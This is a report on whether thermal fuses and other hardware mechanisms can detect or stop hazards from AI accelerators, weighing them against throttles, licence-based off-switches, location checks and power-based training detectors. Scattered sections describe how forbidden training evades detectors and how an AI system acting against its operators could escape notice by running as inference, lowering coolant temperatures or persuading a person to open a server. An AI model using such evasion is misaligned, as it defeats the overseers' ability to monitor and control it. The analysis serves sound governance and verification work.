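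The chip slows down almost immediately. After a cut in cache output or core memory access, performance settles at its new level within 5,000 to 7,000 clock cycles, or about 5 microseconds on an A100. A cut in cache capacity takes about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect, because data already in the cache stays usable until new data replaces it. That is 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, so the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be a mistake. Either way, detection will take up nearly all of the response time, as OpenAI's 30-minute window for checking alarms suggests.

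Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics workloads. The restrictions slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model, except for one physics simulation that relies on the core memories. Switching off processing cores, by contrast, slowed nearly all the programs. An AI system might rewrite its code to suit the reduced resources, but the code in the simulations already adapts well, and Ma and Forzani expect little further gain. The system could also switch to a simpler model, which Ma and Forzani would count as a success.

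These results come from simulations of a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2020, and newer GPUs may respond differently. An 80% cut in performance may give people enough time to investigate an AI system that is behaving strangely. It would do less against an operator breaking a treaty, who could wait five times as long or use five times as many chips to make up for the lost performance. But a false alarm would do little harm, because the chip can return to full speed as soon as someone lifts the restriction.

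### How ready these mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed research from 2022 to 2026 on governing AI hardware, sorted the proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rated each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Some mechanisms have different ratings for different versions.

Seven of the 20 mechanisms monitor chips or their users: cloud billing records, workload classification, customer identity checks, power monitoring, on-chip operation counters, location tracking and chip registries. Six verify claims: secure areas of a processor that can certify a workload, cryptographic proof of training, the guarantee processor, remote checks of a chip's credentials, shared control of training runs and physical inspection. The other seven enforce rules: refusal of service by cloud providers, limits on networking between chips, hardware off-switches, remote disablement, export controls,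 compute licensing and supply chain control.

None of the proposed shutdown mechanisms is a passive thermal trigger. Power monitoring does use heat, because infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre to inspectors, but the heat does not switch off any chips.

The mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable now are mostly administrative, such as export controls, inspections and refusal of service. Hardware off-switches and the guarantee processor require R&D. Ansari rates remote disablement as requiring R&D technically and as speculative politically, since few countries would want a foreign government to be able to turn off their computers. The least radical version may be the closest to deployment. In a RAND proposal that Ansari cites, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance. RAND compared this with a product Intel already sold, which unlocks processor features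 for a fee.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a design is finished, makers would need one to four years to add the new circuits to all the leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the makers start work.

### What Congress and NVIDIA are doing

American policy has so far focused on finding chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the exporter could meet the draft's requirements through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. These methods could show that a chip had gone missing but would not switch it off.

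The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

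The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could do the tracking. This claim rests on Foster's recollection, because the representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

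NVIDIA's own conduct gave it some support on 30 November, when the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether the GPUs are where they should be.

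The method works because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 km away. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and adds that NVIDIA has set no start date for the requirement. Twenty miles is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. Rough location tracking is therefore evidently feasible, at least where the operator cooperates, but it is less certain to work against a determined smuggler.

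NVIDIA opposes adding an off-switch to its chips. In August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator questioned the company about suspected back doors in its H20 chip, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch is a permanent flaw that the owner can't control, that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit it, and that it would damage trust in American technology. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. Reber rejected the comparison with phones that can be locked or wiped remotely, because the phone's owner controls those features.

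Reber's argument is strongest against a switch that obeys an "off" command, since anyone who can forge the command can shut down every chip that accepts it. Petrie's design has no such command, and a forged licence would only keep a chip running. But an attacker who destroyed the authoriser's keys, or kept licences from reaching a country, could still cause a mass shutdown. A thermal fuse takes no messages, so a remote attacker has no command to forge. Fleet Intelligence has no actuator, so it also avoids the problem, although NVIDIA now requires some customers to run it.

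Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, probably a version of the Chip Security Act, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

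### The thermal fuse beside the other designs

In this comparison, "requires R&D" is Ansari's rating.

| Design | Trigger | Actuator | What it depends on | Afterwards | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal fuse on the board | Heat melts a pellet or solder joint | A spring opens a contact | An intact fuse close to the heat | Someone must replace the fuse | On sale, mainly for cars |
| Embedded off-switch | The licence runs out | Thousands of blocks stop essential logic | The authoriser's private key and honest manufacture | A new licence restarts the chip | Requires R&D |
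| Guarantee processor | Its software finds a broken rule or a missed update | It blocks the accelerator | Its firmware, the people who may change the rules, and the enclosure | The chip can run again once it complies | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Powered sensors detect an intrusion | A circuit erases keys and may blow one-time programmable fuses | The sensors and their battery | Permanent if the fuses blow | Requires R&D |
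| Ma and Forzani's throttle | A classifier on the chip or a signed message | Circuits restrict the cache and memory | The classifier or the sender of the message | Full speed returns when the restriction ends | Simulated |
| Temperature protection under FIPS 140-3 | A powered sensor detects abnormal heat or cold | The module shuts down or erases its secrets | The sensor, its power supply and the response circuit | Erased secrets are gone | On sale in cryptographic modules |
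| Fleet Intelligence | Software finds a GPU in the wrong place | None | The operator's cooperation | People decide what to do | In use |

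## Which hazards show up as heat

A thermal fuse can guard against a hazard only if the hazard makes the accelerator hotter than ordinary work does. Of the four hazards that motivate an off-switch, only cooling and electrical faults reliably do this. The other three, smuggling, forbidden computation and a misbehaving AI system, barely change the accelerator's temperature, and whoever controls the accelerator can lower it.

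### How much a trip reveals

A trigger is informative if it trips much more often when the hazard is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = chance of a trip when the hazard is present ÷ chance of a trip when it is absent

A trip multiplies the odds that the hazard is present by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The fusible plug had a high likelihood ratio. Suppose a boiler runs short of water on one day in 1,000. The plug melts on nine out of ten such days and fails on the tenth because it is full of oxide. When there is plenty of water, scale or bad metal still melts a plug on one day in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000. Over 10,000 days, nine plugs melt because of low water and about one melts for another reason, so a crew that finds a melted plug can be about 90% sure the water was low.

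Suppose there are 100,000 accelerators with thermal fuses, and 1,000 of them are being used for a training run that a treaty forbids. Each fuse opens only at temperatures above those at which the active layers shut the chip down. Cooling faults and ageing open one fuse in 1,000 each year. The forbidden run doesn't make these faults more likely, so the rate is the same in both groups and the likelihood ratio is 1. About 100 fuses open during the year, one of them in the forbidden run. An inspector who investigated every opened fuse would be no more likely to find the run than one who checked the same number of accelerators at random, and the other 999 accelerators in the run would keep working.

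A high ratio is not enough. A fuse that opened in one forbidden run in a million, and never at any other time, would have an infinite ratio but stop almost no forbidden runs. Lowering the opening temperature would make the fuse open more often in both forbidden and permitted use. If an 80 °C fuse opened on 60% of the accelerators in forbidden runs and on 50% of those doing heavy permitted work, the ratio would be only 1.2, and owners doing that permitted work would lose half their accelerators.

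### Faults that heat the board

A stopped pump, warm coolant or a failed power component heats the board directly, as low water in a boiler heated the fusible plug. If every active layer of protection has also failed, and the fuse is in the wrong place for half of these faults, it still opens in the other half. It opens in only one healthy accelerator in 1,000 over a year, so the likelihood ratio is 500.

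Milder cooling faults may hardly raise the temperature, because the chip throttles and slows down instead. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite measurements in which overheating GPUs, busy processors and congested network links slowed training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A fuse would not trip in the overheating cases, which is the correct behavior.

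Some electrical faults also produce little heat at first. A cracked solder joint may stop the chip, which is safe. Coolant that drips onto a live board can cause a short circuit before anything near the thermal fuse warms up, and an ordinary overcurrent fuse would respond sooner.

### A smuggled chip in a well-cooled building

Smuggled accelerators run no hotter than legal ones in a building with good cooling, and buyers have a strong reason to cool them properly because they paid for them.

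Smuggled accelerators might overheat more often than lawful ones if their installations are makeshift. If the fuse opened each year on two in 1,000 smuggled accelerators and one in 1,000 lawful ones, an open fuse would be slight evidence of smuggling, with a likelihood ratio of 2. But 998 of every 1,000 smuggled accelerators would still be running at the end of the year.

A smuggled chip is illegal because of where it is, and a location check measures that. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence that smugglers have already diverted AI chips on a large scale, and suggest that location checks would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have theirs. The number of chips to check could be large. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use public data to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators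 could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Some of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, and a chip's temperature would not help to distinguish their chips from smuggled ones.

### A forbidden run can be the cooler one

Rules about AI training often set a threshold for the total number of operations in a run. From October 2023 to January 2025, for example, a US executive order required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip's temperature depends on its current workload, so passing such a threshold doesn't raise it.

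The temperature formula shows that a forbidden run can even be cooler than a permitted one. In this example, two sites use the same model of GPU. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* gives the design power of the GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 as 1,200 W, so the forbidden run uses that and the permitted run uses slightly less. The thermal resistance is assumed.

| | Permitted run | Forbidden run |
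|---|---|---|
| Coolant temperature | 40 °C | 20 °C |
| Power | 1,000 W | 1,200 W |
| Thermal resistance | 0.04 °C per watt | 0.04 °C per watt |
| Rise above the coolant | 40 °C | 48 °C |
| Junction temperature | 80 °C | 68 °C |

The forbidden run draws 20% more power than the permitted run but is 12 °C cooler. Its chip would have to draw 1,500 W, well above its design power, to reach 80 °C. Any fuse that stays closed during the permitted run will therefore stay closed during the forbidden one.

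Both coolant temperatures are realistic. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) lists ASHRAE's classes for the water a building supplies to its cooling equipment. Their upper limits range from 17 to 45 °C, with a further class for anything warmer, and every class allows water as cold as 2 °C. At the thermal resistance in the table, the 28 °C difference between 17 and 45 °C changes the junction temperature as much as 700 W of chip power would.

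A lawful operator may also have good reasons to cool with warm water. In a simulated data centre, Ko and colleagues found that warm-water cooling used 37.9% less energy overall than air cooling and consumed no water on site. A temperature limit strict enough to catch forbidden runs could penalise operators who use warm water to save energy.

Measurements on real servers show the same effect. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers in one data centre, each with eight H100 GPUs. One had cold plates connected to water at 20 °C, and the other used air. Under load, the liquid-cooled GPUs ran at 41 to 50 °C and the air-cooled ones at 54 to 72 °C. The cooler GPUs did 17% more work in a two-hour stress test, averaging 54 trillion operations a second each, compared with 46 trillion for the air-cooled ones.

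### An AI system may need very little computation

An AI system can do serious harm with little computation. Suppose a server with eight GPUs produces 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, a second across all its users. An AI agent that writes a million tokens while breaking into another company's network uses 100 seconds of the server's output, about 0.1% of the day's total. Deleting a log or sending a password to an accomplice would take far fewer tokens.

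If the server is already at full load, those tokens displace other users' tokens and its power draw hardly changes. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in tests that OpenAI had started, so its staff would have expected the accelerators to be busy.

An AI system could also start a large job on idle accelerators, perhaps to run extra copies of itself. The accelerators would warm noticeably, and a person or program watching for unexpected activity might detect the change. But the accelerators would reach only ordinary working temperatures, far below the point where a fuse should open.

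Checking who started a process doesn't help much either, because an AI agent may act against that person's wishes while staying within its permissions, as Ma and Forzani point out. The harm then depends on what the agent's outputs mean, and generating a harmful command takes about as much energy as generating a harmless one of the same length.

### Control over the temperature

A chip's temperature also depends on settings that its operator controls. The power used to switch transistors is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. Lowering the clock speed by 20% and the voltage by 10% reduces that power to 0.8 × 0.9² = 65% of its original value. In the forbidden run above, the chip would then draw about 780 W if switching accounted for all its power. Its junction would fall from 68 to 51 °C, and the run would take 25% longer. Operators make such adjustments to save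 electricity, so a lower temperature is not suspicious in itself.

Even a perfect reading of the chip's power would give only a loose limit on how much computation it had done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an A100 GPU used per operation and found that it varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format. They calculated that, in the worst case, a normal-looking energy total could hide undeclared work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, if the inspector had only a power meter. If the inspector had much more information and the operator accepted strict conditions, the figure fell to about 6%. Temperature is an even cruder measurement because it also depends on the cooling.

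#### Throttling hides the difference

Modern GPUs change their own power draw even when no one is trying to conceal anything. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) describes how the H100 adjusts its voltage and clock speed according to its workload and temperature. A GPU running a demanding program may therefore get no hotter than one running an easier program.

*Hot Pixels* (2023) reports temperatures from the built-in GPU of an Apple M1 laptop as it ran a series of simple programs, each repeating one arithmetic instruction. Once the GPU had settled, nearly all the programs gave temperatures too similar to tell apart, but the full records of temperature over time were clearly different for most of them. An Intel GPU in the same study kept switching between two clock speeds, apparently to stay below 100 °C.

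A thermostat has a similar effect in a house. The indoor temperature indicates little about the weather because the heating compensates for it, but the fuel bill varies with the weather.

#### AI systems that run the cooling

AI systems already control the cooling in some data centres. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. Two years later, Google said a newer version was controlling cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted which settings would use the least energy, and sent them to the building's local controls. Those controls checked the settings against safety limits before applying them, and staff could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

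This system managed only cooling, so it is not an example of an AI model protecting its own hardware from a shutdown. But a general-purpose AI agent with access to the same controls could lower the coolant temperature within the permitted limits, just as an employee could.

*Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* proposes a controller that manages cooling and computing together while keeping the GPUs below a set temperature. It can change the GPUs' clock speed in about 50 milliseconds, much faster than a cold plate warms up. An outsider can learn less from temperature alone as such a controller gets better at its job.

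### Finding a data centre by its heat

Heat is more useful for finding a large undeclared data centre than for judging what one chip is doing, because heat has to leave the building whatever the chips compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising because this heat is difficult to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously. But it says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

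Koopmanschap and Barten find that size matters a great deal. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and usually has large cooling towers or chillers, though the computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If every data centre of this kind had one, a tower on a small building would give a likelihood ratio of about 33 in favour of its being such a data centre.

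At a tenth of that size, a data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43% of US commercial buildings have. Seeing such a unit therefore multiplies the odds that a building houses a data centre of this size by at most 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3.

In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Yet one proposed treaty they review would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

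Water can also carry the heat away. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). But that plant releases its water at one place on the surface. A group of underwater data centres would produce much less heat and spread it out at depth, so less of it would show at the surface.

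### Recognising training by its rhythm

The most promising physical signals come from changes over seconds or less. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using the whole cluster's power and network traffic and its processor and memory activity. The operators were cooperating, and nobody was trying to disguise the work. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power, and no systematic tests of classifiers against evasion. Four studies published since then have begun to fill these gaps.

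In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, taking nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier first decides whether the work is AI at all, partly from absolute levels such as average power. It then separates training from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, using only patterns over time.

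One test checked whether a fixed measure could distinguish training from other workloads. Of 286 non-training workloads, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so a limit on that ratio would have flagged about a third of the harmless workloads.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. An inspector can own such a probe, whereas the GPU's own readings pass through software that the operator controls. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters. The GPU spends much of this step waiting for memory, so its power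 briefly drops.

In large training runs, groups of GPUs calculate together, drawing high power, and then exchange results, drawing less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply and a program that tracked the cycle even as its speed drifted. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute recordings without a main training run.

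Kimpson (2026) reversed the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a program that learned only what permitted work looked like on one H200 and flagged everything else. He hid 188 short episodes of training, some only five seconds long, among permitted inference. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

#### What a fuse does to the rhythm

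A thermal fuse would lose nearly all of this information. Suppose a GPU averages 1,000 W during training but alternates every half second between 1,150 and 850 W. With the half-kilogram copper cold plate from the earlier examples, the plate's temperature rises and falls by about 0.4 °C. The temperature of a fuse with a one-second time constant would vary by less than 0.1 °C. Inference at a steady 1,000 W would bring the fuse to almost the same temperature.

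Averaging can spoil electrical measurements too. Kimpson and colleagues found that their program still worked well when each meter reading averaged the power over half a second, but it detected only about a third of the training runs when each reading covered a full second.

The fuse's threshold then discards most of the remaining information. Twenty power readings a second give 6,000 numbers in five minutes, which a program can search for a rhythm. A fuse shows only whether it has blown, and it can blow only once. Two workloads with quite different rhythms are indistinguishable if neither heats the fuse enough to blow it.

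Continuous temperature records can help identify what a computer is running. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a classifier used only temperature features to distinguish eight types of workload on ordinary hardware standing in for a car's computer. It scored 0.73, where guessing would score 0.125 and a perfect classifier 1. *Energon* (2025) combined GPU power and temperature fluctuations to identify a language model's family with more than 89% accuracy. Both used sensors and software to analyse many readings, which a passive fuse can't do.

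#### False alarms and disguised training

The four newer studies used different equipment and workloads, so their results are not directly comparable:

| Study | What it measured | Training detected | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Detection of the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from each GPU | 98.9% | 3.06% | 32 | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU | 97% accuracy over three classes | No single comparable figure | – | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
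| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% | 1% | At least 96 | 27% of five-minute recordings |
| Kimpson | Current to one GPU | At least 99.9%, including disguised training | 0.6% during text generation | About 170 | At least 99.9% |

A likelihood ratio of 32 is far better than a thermal fuse would achieve, but it still means many false alarms when the hazard is rare. Suppose one GPU in 1,000 is secretly training. Given one 30-second recording from each of 1,000 GPUs, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would raise about one correct alarm and 31 false ones. Two independent alarms from the same GPU would multiply the odds that it is secretly training by about 1,000. But a harmless program that triggered one false alarm would probably trigger another, so the second alarm would add less evidence.

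Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a large data centre would need a much lower rate before alarms could safely switch off GPUs automatically.

The other weakness is that evaders can disguise forbidden work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had its lowest detection rates against evaders who could study the inner workings of an earlier version. When the researchers added examples of a disguise to the training data, the classifier detected it every time, so detection depends heavily on whether the inspector has seen the method before. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also reduced training speed by 28 to 69%.

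Longer monitoring also improves detection. The disguise that was hardest to detect with the simulated power meter hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but a test that combined a full day of recordings detected 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

The monitor that learns permitted work can fail without warning if its reference recordings are wrong. In one of Kimpson's tests, the monitor learned from text generation alone, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold also included an idle GPU. This set the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so an inspector might have taken the lack of alarms for compliance. Kimpson exposed the fault by showing the monitor undisguised training and checking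 whether it responded, but this check doesn't reveal every way of corrupting the recordings.

None of these studies measured a real data centre from outside while its operator adapted to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight GPUs, and Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The simulated power meter responds to rhythm in power draw rather than to training, so other repetitive work could set it off. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand on the grid could also hide the rhythm.

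Even with a perfect training detector, inspectors would need more information to enforce most rules. Small and large training runs have the same kind of rhythm, so to enforce a treaty that allows only small ones, inspectors would also need to know how many chips are involved and for how long. An AI system acting against its operators would usually be running as inference, which is the permitted work in these studies. A detector that separates training from inference would treat the system's harmful and harmless outputs alike, so the detector's likelihood ratio for that hazard would be close to 1.

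## Tampering, false trips and deliberate triggering

Even a fuse meant only for cooling and electrical faults can create new problems. Someone may bypass it, leaving the accelerator powered during a fault. It may open when the accelerator is in no danger. An attacker may also overheat the accelerator to open the fuse.

### Bypassing a fuse on the board

A thermal fuse on a circuit board protects the accelerator only while all the current passes through it. Anyone who can remove the board and solder can bypass the fuse or replace it with a part that never opens. The accelerator then works as before, and the change has no effect until the next serious fault.

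Boiler crews disabled their plugs with plaster and cast iron, and they had a motive to hide a melted plug. Farm Collector quotes a 1903 manual which says that letting the plug melt proves an engineer is careless, and that employers should be less willing to hire him. An engineer who believed this might well refill the hole without telling anyone. A technician whose employer counts every lost hour of computing would have a similar reason to bridge a fuse that keeps opening.

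In the early years of American steamboats, a panel advising a city council proposed two safety valves for each boiler, with one locked so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposal, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Federal law later punished anyone who obstructed a safety valve, in a section of the US Revised Statutes (*Title 52 Steam Vessels*) that directly follows the one on safety valves and fusible plugs.

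Working engineers could also resist a device openly. After the Steamboat Act of 1852, the Treasury Department introduced the Evans safety guard, which, like the fusible plug, relied on a melting alloy. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the guard as a failure of scientific technology and the engineers' response as a rebellion.

Bypassing a thermal fuse takes physical work, such as soldering a wire across it, so the fuse is much safer from a hacker or an AI system than from a technician. All three can tamper with electronic protection. *MATTER* (2024) describes an attack on the chips in mobile devices that inserts false temperature signals between the sensor and the unit that manages heat. The sensor keeps working correctly, but the chip responds to the wrong temperature and can lose up to 73% of its performance. A thermal fuse sends no signal that an attacker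 could falsify. Software can still change the real temperature, and an AI system might persuade or pay a person to open the server.

### Putting the fuse out of reach

A chip maker could build the fuse into the package, the sealed housing around the chip. Anyone trying to reach the fuse would then have to open the package, which could easily ruin the chip. The fuse would also be closer to the transistors, so its temperature would follow theirs with less delay.

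A small fuse inside the accelerator package could not handle the main supply current. It could interrupt only a small current, such as the one in the enable line that keeps the voltage regulators running. That line has to leave the package to reach the regulators, and someone with physical access to the board could connect a substitute signal there.

If the fuse instead cut the supply to the chip's internal clock, it would be much harder to bypass from outside than a fuse on the board. It would do less to prevent a fire, however, because the chip would stop computing but the main supply would stay connected, and a short circuit inside the chip could keep heating it.

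Alternatively, the maker could leave an ordinary fuse on the board and seal the whole accelerator in a tamper-responding enclosure, like the locked safety valve. The fuse could still cut the main supply, but replacing it would set off the tamper response unless the design allowed for supervised repairs.

In both designs, the measure that stops a smuggler from bypassing the fuse also stops an honest owner from replacing it. How much this burdens the owner depends on how often fuses open by mistake.

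### When a whole building overheats

Fusible plugs sometimes melted "without apparent cause", according to a 1928 textbook cited in Farm Collector's survey, but each false trip stopped only one boiler. Accelerators share pumps, chillers and control systems, so one fault can overheat thousands of them at once.

On 27 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported that CME told clients about it in a one-line email at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, while most of Wall Street was away for Thanksgiving. The outage lasted more than ten hours and disrupted markets from Tokyo to London.

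The data centre never lost power. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse, and several chillers eventually failed.

The data centre's owner, CyrusOne, first told clients of a problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time that day, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). That was more than 16 hours before CME's email. CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it, because the information it had suggested the outage would be short.

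Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a similar failure on 7 May 2026, when temperatures rose rapidly at a single data centre in northern Virginia, as Reuters reported. AWS said that servers "automatically shut down" above their temperature limits to protect the hardware, according to company updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS took about 21 and a half hours to restore cooling to its earlier capacity, and most of the affected virtual machines and storage then recovered. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had problems for about seven of those hours.

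A very small electrical disturbance can shut down a data centre's cooling. On 15 July 2026, the mains voltage at a data centre that Google uses in the Netherlands dropped for three milliseconds. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) reports that the chiller controller then went offline and the pumps that circulate chilled water did not restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had already put the backup cooling out of action.

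About two hours after the voltage drop, the hall reached 44 °C, above the safe limit for the machines. Six storage clusters had already shut down automatically, and Google's engineers turned off every other machine they could reach. Workers started the pumps by switching them from automatic to manual control. The disruption lasted almost 15 hours, but the affected customers' servers all restarted and passed their health checks.

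AI data centres have had cooling failures too. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, had a cooling fault on 20 November 2026 and turned off some of its computers to reduce the heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). The incident lasted 17 hours and 39 minutes. Six days after it began, another cooling fault at the same site affected liquid-cooled GPU servers in one hall, outages.live reported.

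These failures can happen even with spare cooling equipment, because the spares can share a weakness. In Tokyo in August 2019, one faulty control system disabled several redundant cooling systems, according to an AWS statement in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. In July 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed at once in a Google data centre in London. The last customers waited 35 hours and 15 minutes for their machines to return, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2022).

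#### Would the fuses have opened?

A fuse that opens at 140 °C or more would probably have stayed closed in all of these incidents, because the machines turned off first. Once off, a board in Google's overheated hall would have cooled to roughly the surrounding air temperature.

The danger grows if a designer chooses a fuse with a lower rated temperature to save the chip or serve as an off-switch. Suppose air-cooled chips run at 72 °C when the incoming air is at 25 °C. If that air warms to 44 °C and the chips' power stays the same, they reach 91 °C. 90 °C fuses in close contact with the chips could then open throughout the hall at almost the same time. Fuses weakened by undetected ageing might also open, even if rated for a higher temperature.

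A fleet can also overheat when the building's cooling is working properly. *Working with GPUs* (vineethac, 2026) describes servers with eight H100 GPUs each that began failing stress tests after a routine firmware upgrade. The new firmware controlled the fans differently, but the upgrade kept the old fan settings, as designed. The fans therefore sped up too slowly under heavy load, and GPUs passed 87 °C and throttled.

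The GPUs had no fault and passed every test with the fans at full speed. The engineer erased the old settings and restarted the servers, which solved the problem without replacing any parts. A permanent fuse that opened at those temperatures would have disabled healthy GPUs in every server that received the upgrade and then ran a heavy workload, because of one outdated setting.

### Permanent and resettable devices

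A resettable thermal cut-out can also be passive. One common type contains a disc made of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. At a set temperature, the disc snaps into a different shape and pushes the contacts apart. Some cut-outs close again when they cool, while others stay open until someone presses a button. Those with a button are safer for an accelerator, because the self-resetting kind would keep reconnecting a faulty board.

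A simple calculation shows what permanence could cost. The assumptions are:

- A data centre has 10,000 accelerators. Each costs $40,000 to replace and earns $3 an hour.
- Once in ten years, a cooling failure falsely trips the devices on 2,000 of them.
- Resetting a cut-out takes 12 hours and $10 of labour. Replacing a fuse on the board takes two weeks and $500. If the fuse is inside the package, the owner has to buy a new accelerator and wait eight weeks for it.
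- Each year, one accelerator in 100,000 has a fault that would start a fire and cause $1 million of damage. All three devices prevent it, which saves this data centre an average of $100,000 a year.

| Device | Cost of each false trip | Cost of one cooling failure | Average cost per year | Share of devices that could trip in each failure before the costs exceed the savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable cut-out | $46 | $92,000 | $9,200 | All of them |
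| Permanent fuse on the board | About $1,500 | $3 million | $300,000 | 6.6% |
| Permanent fuse in the package | About $44,000 | $88 million | $8.8 million | 0.23% |

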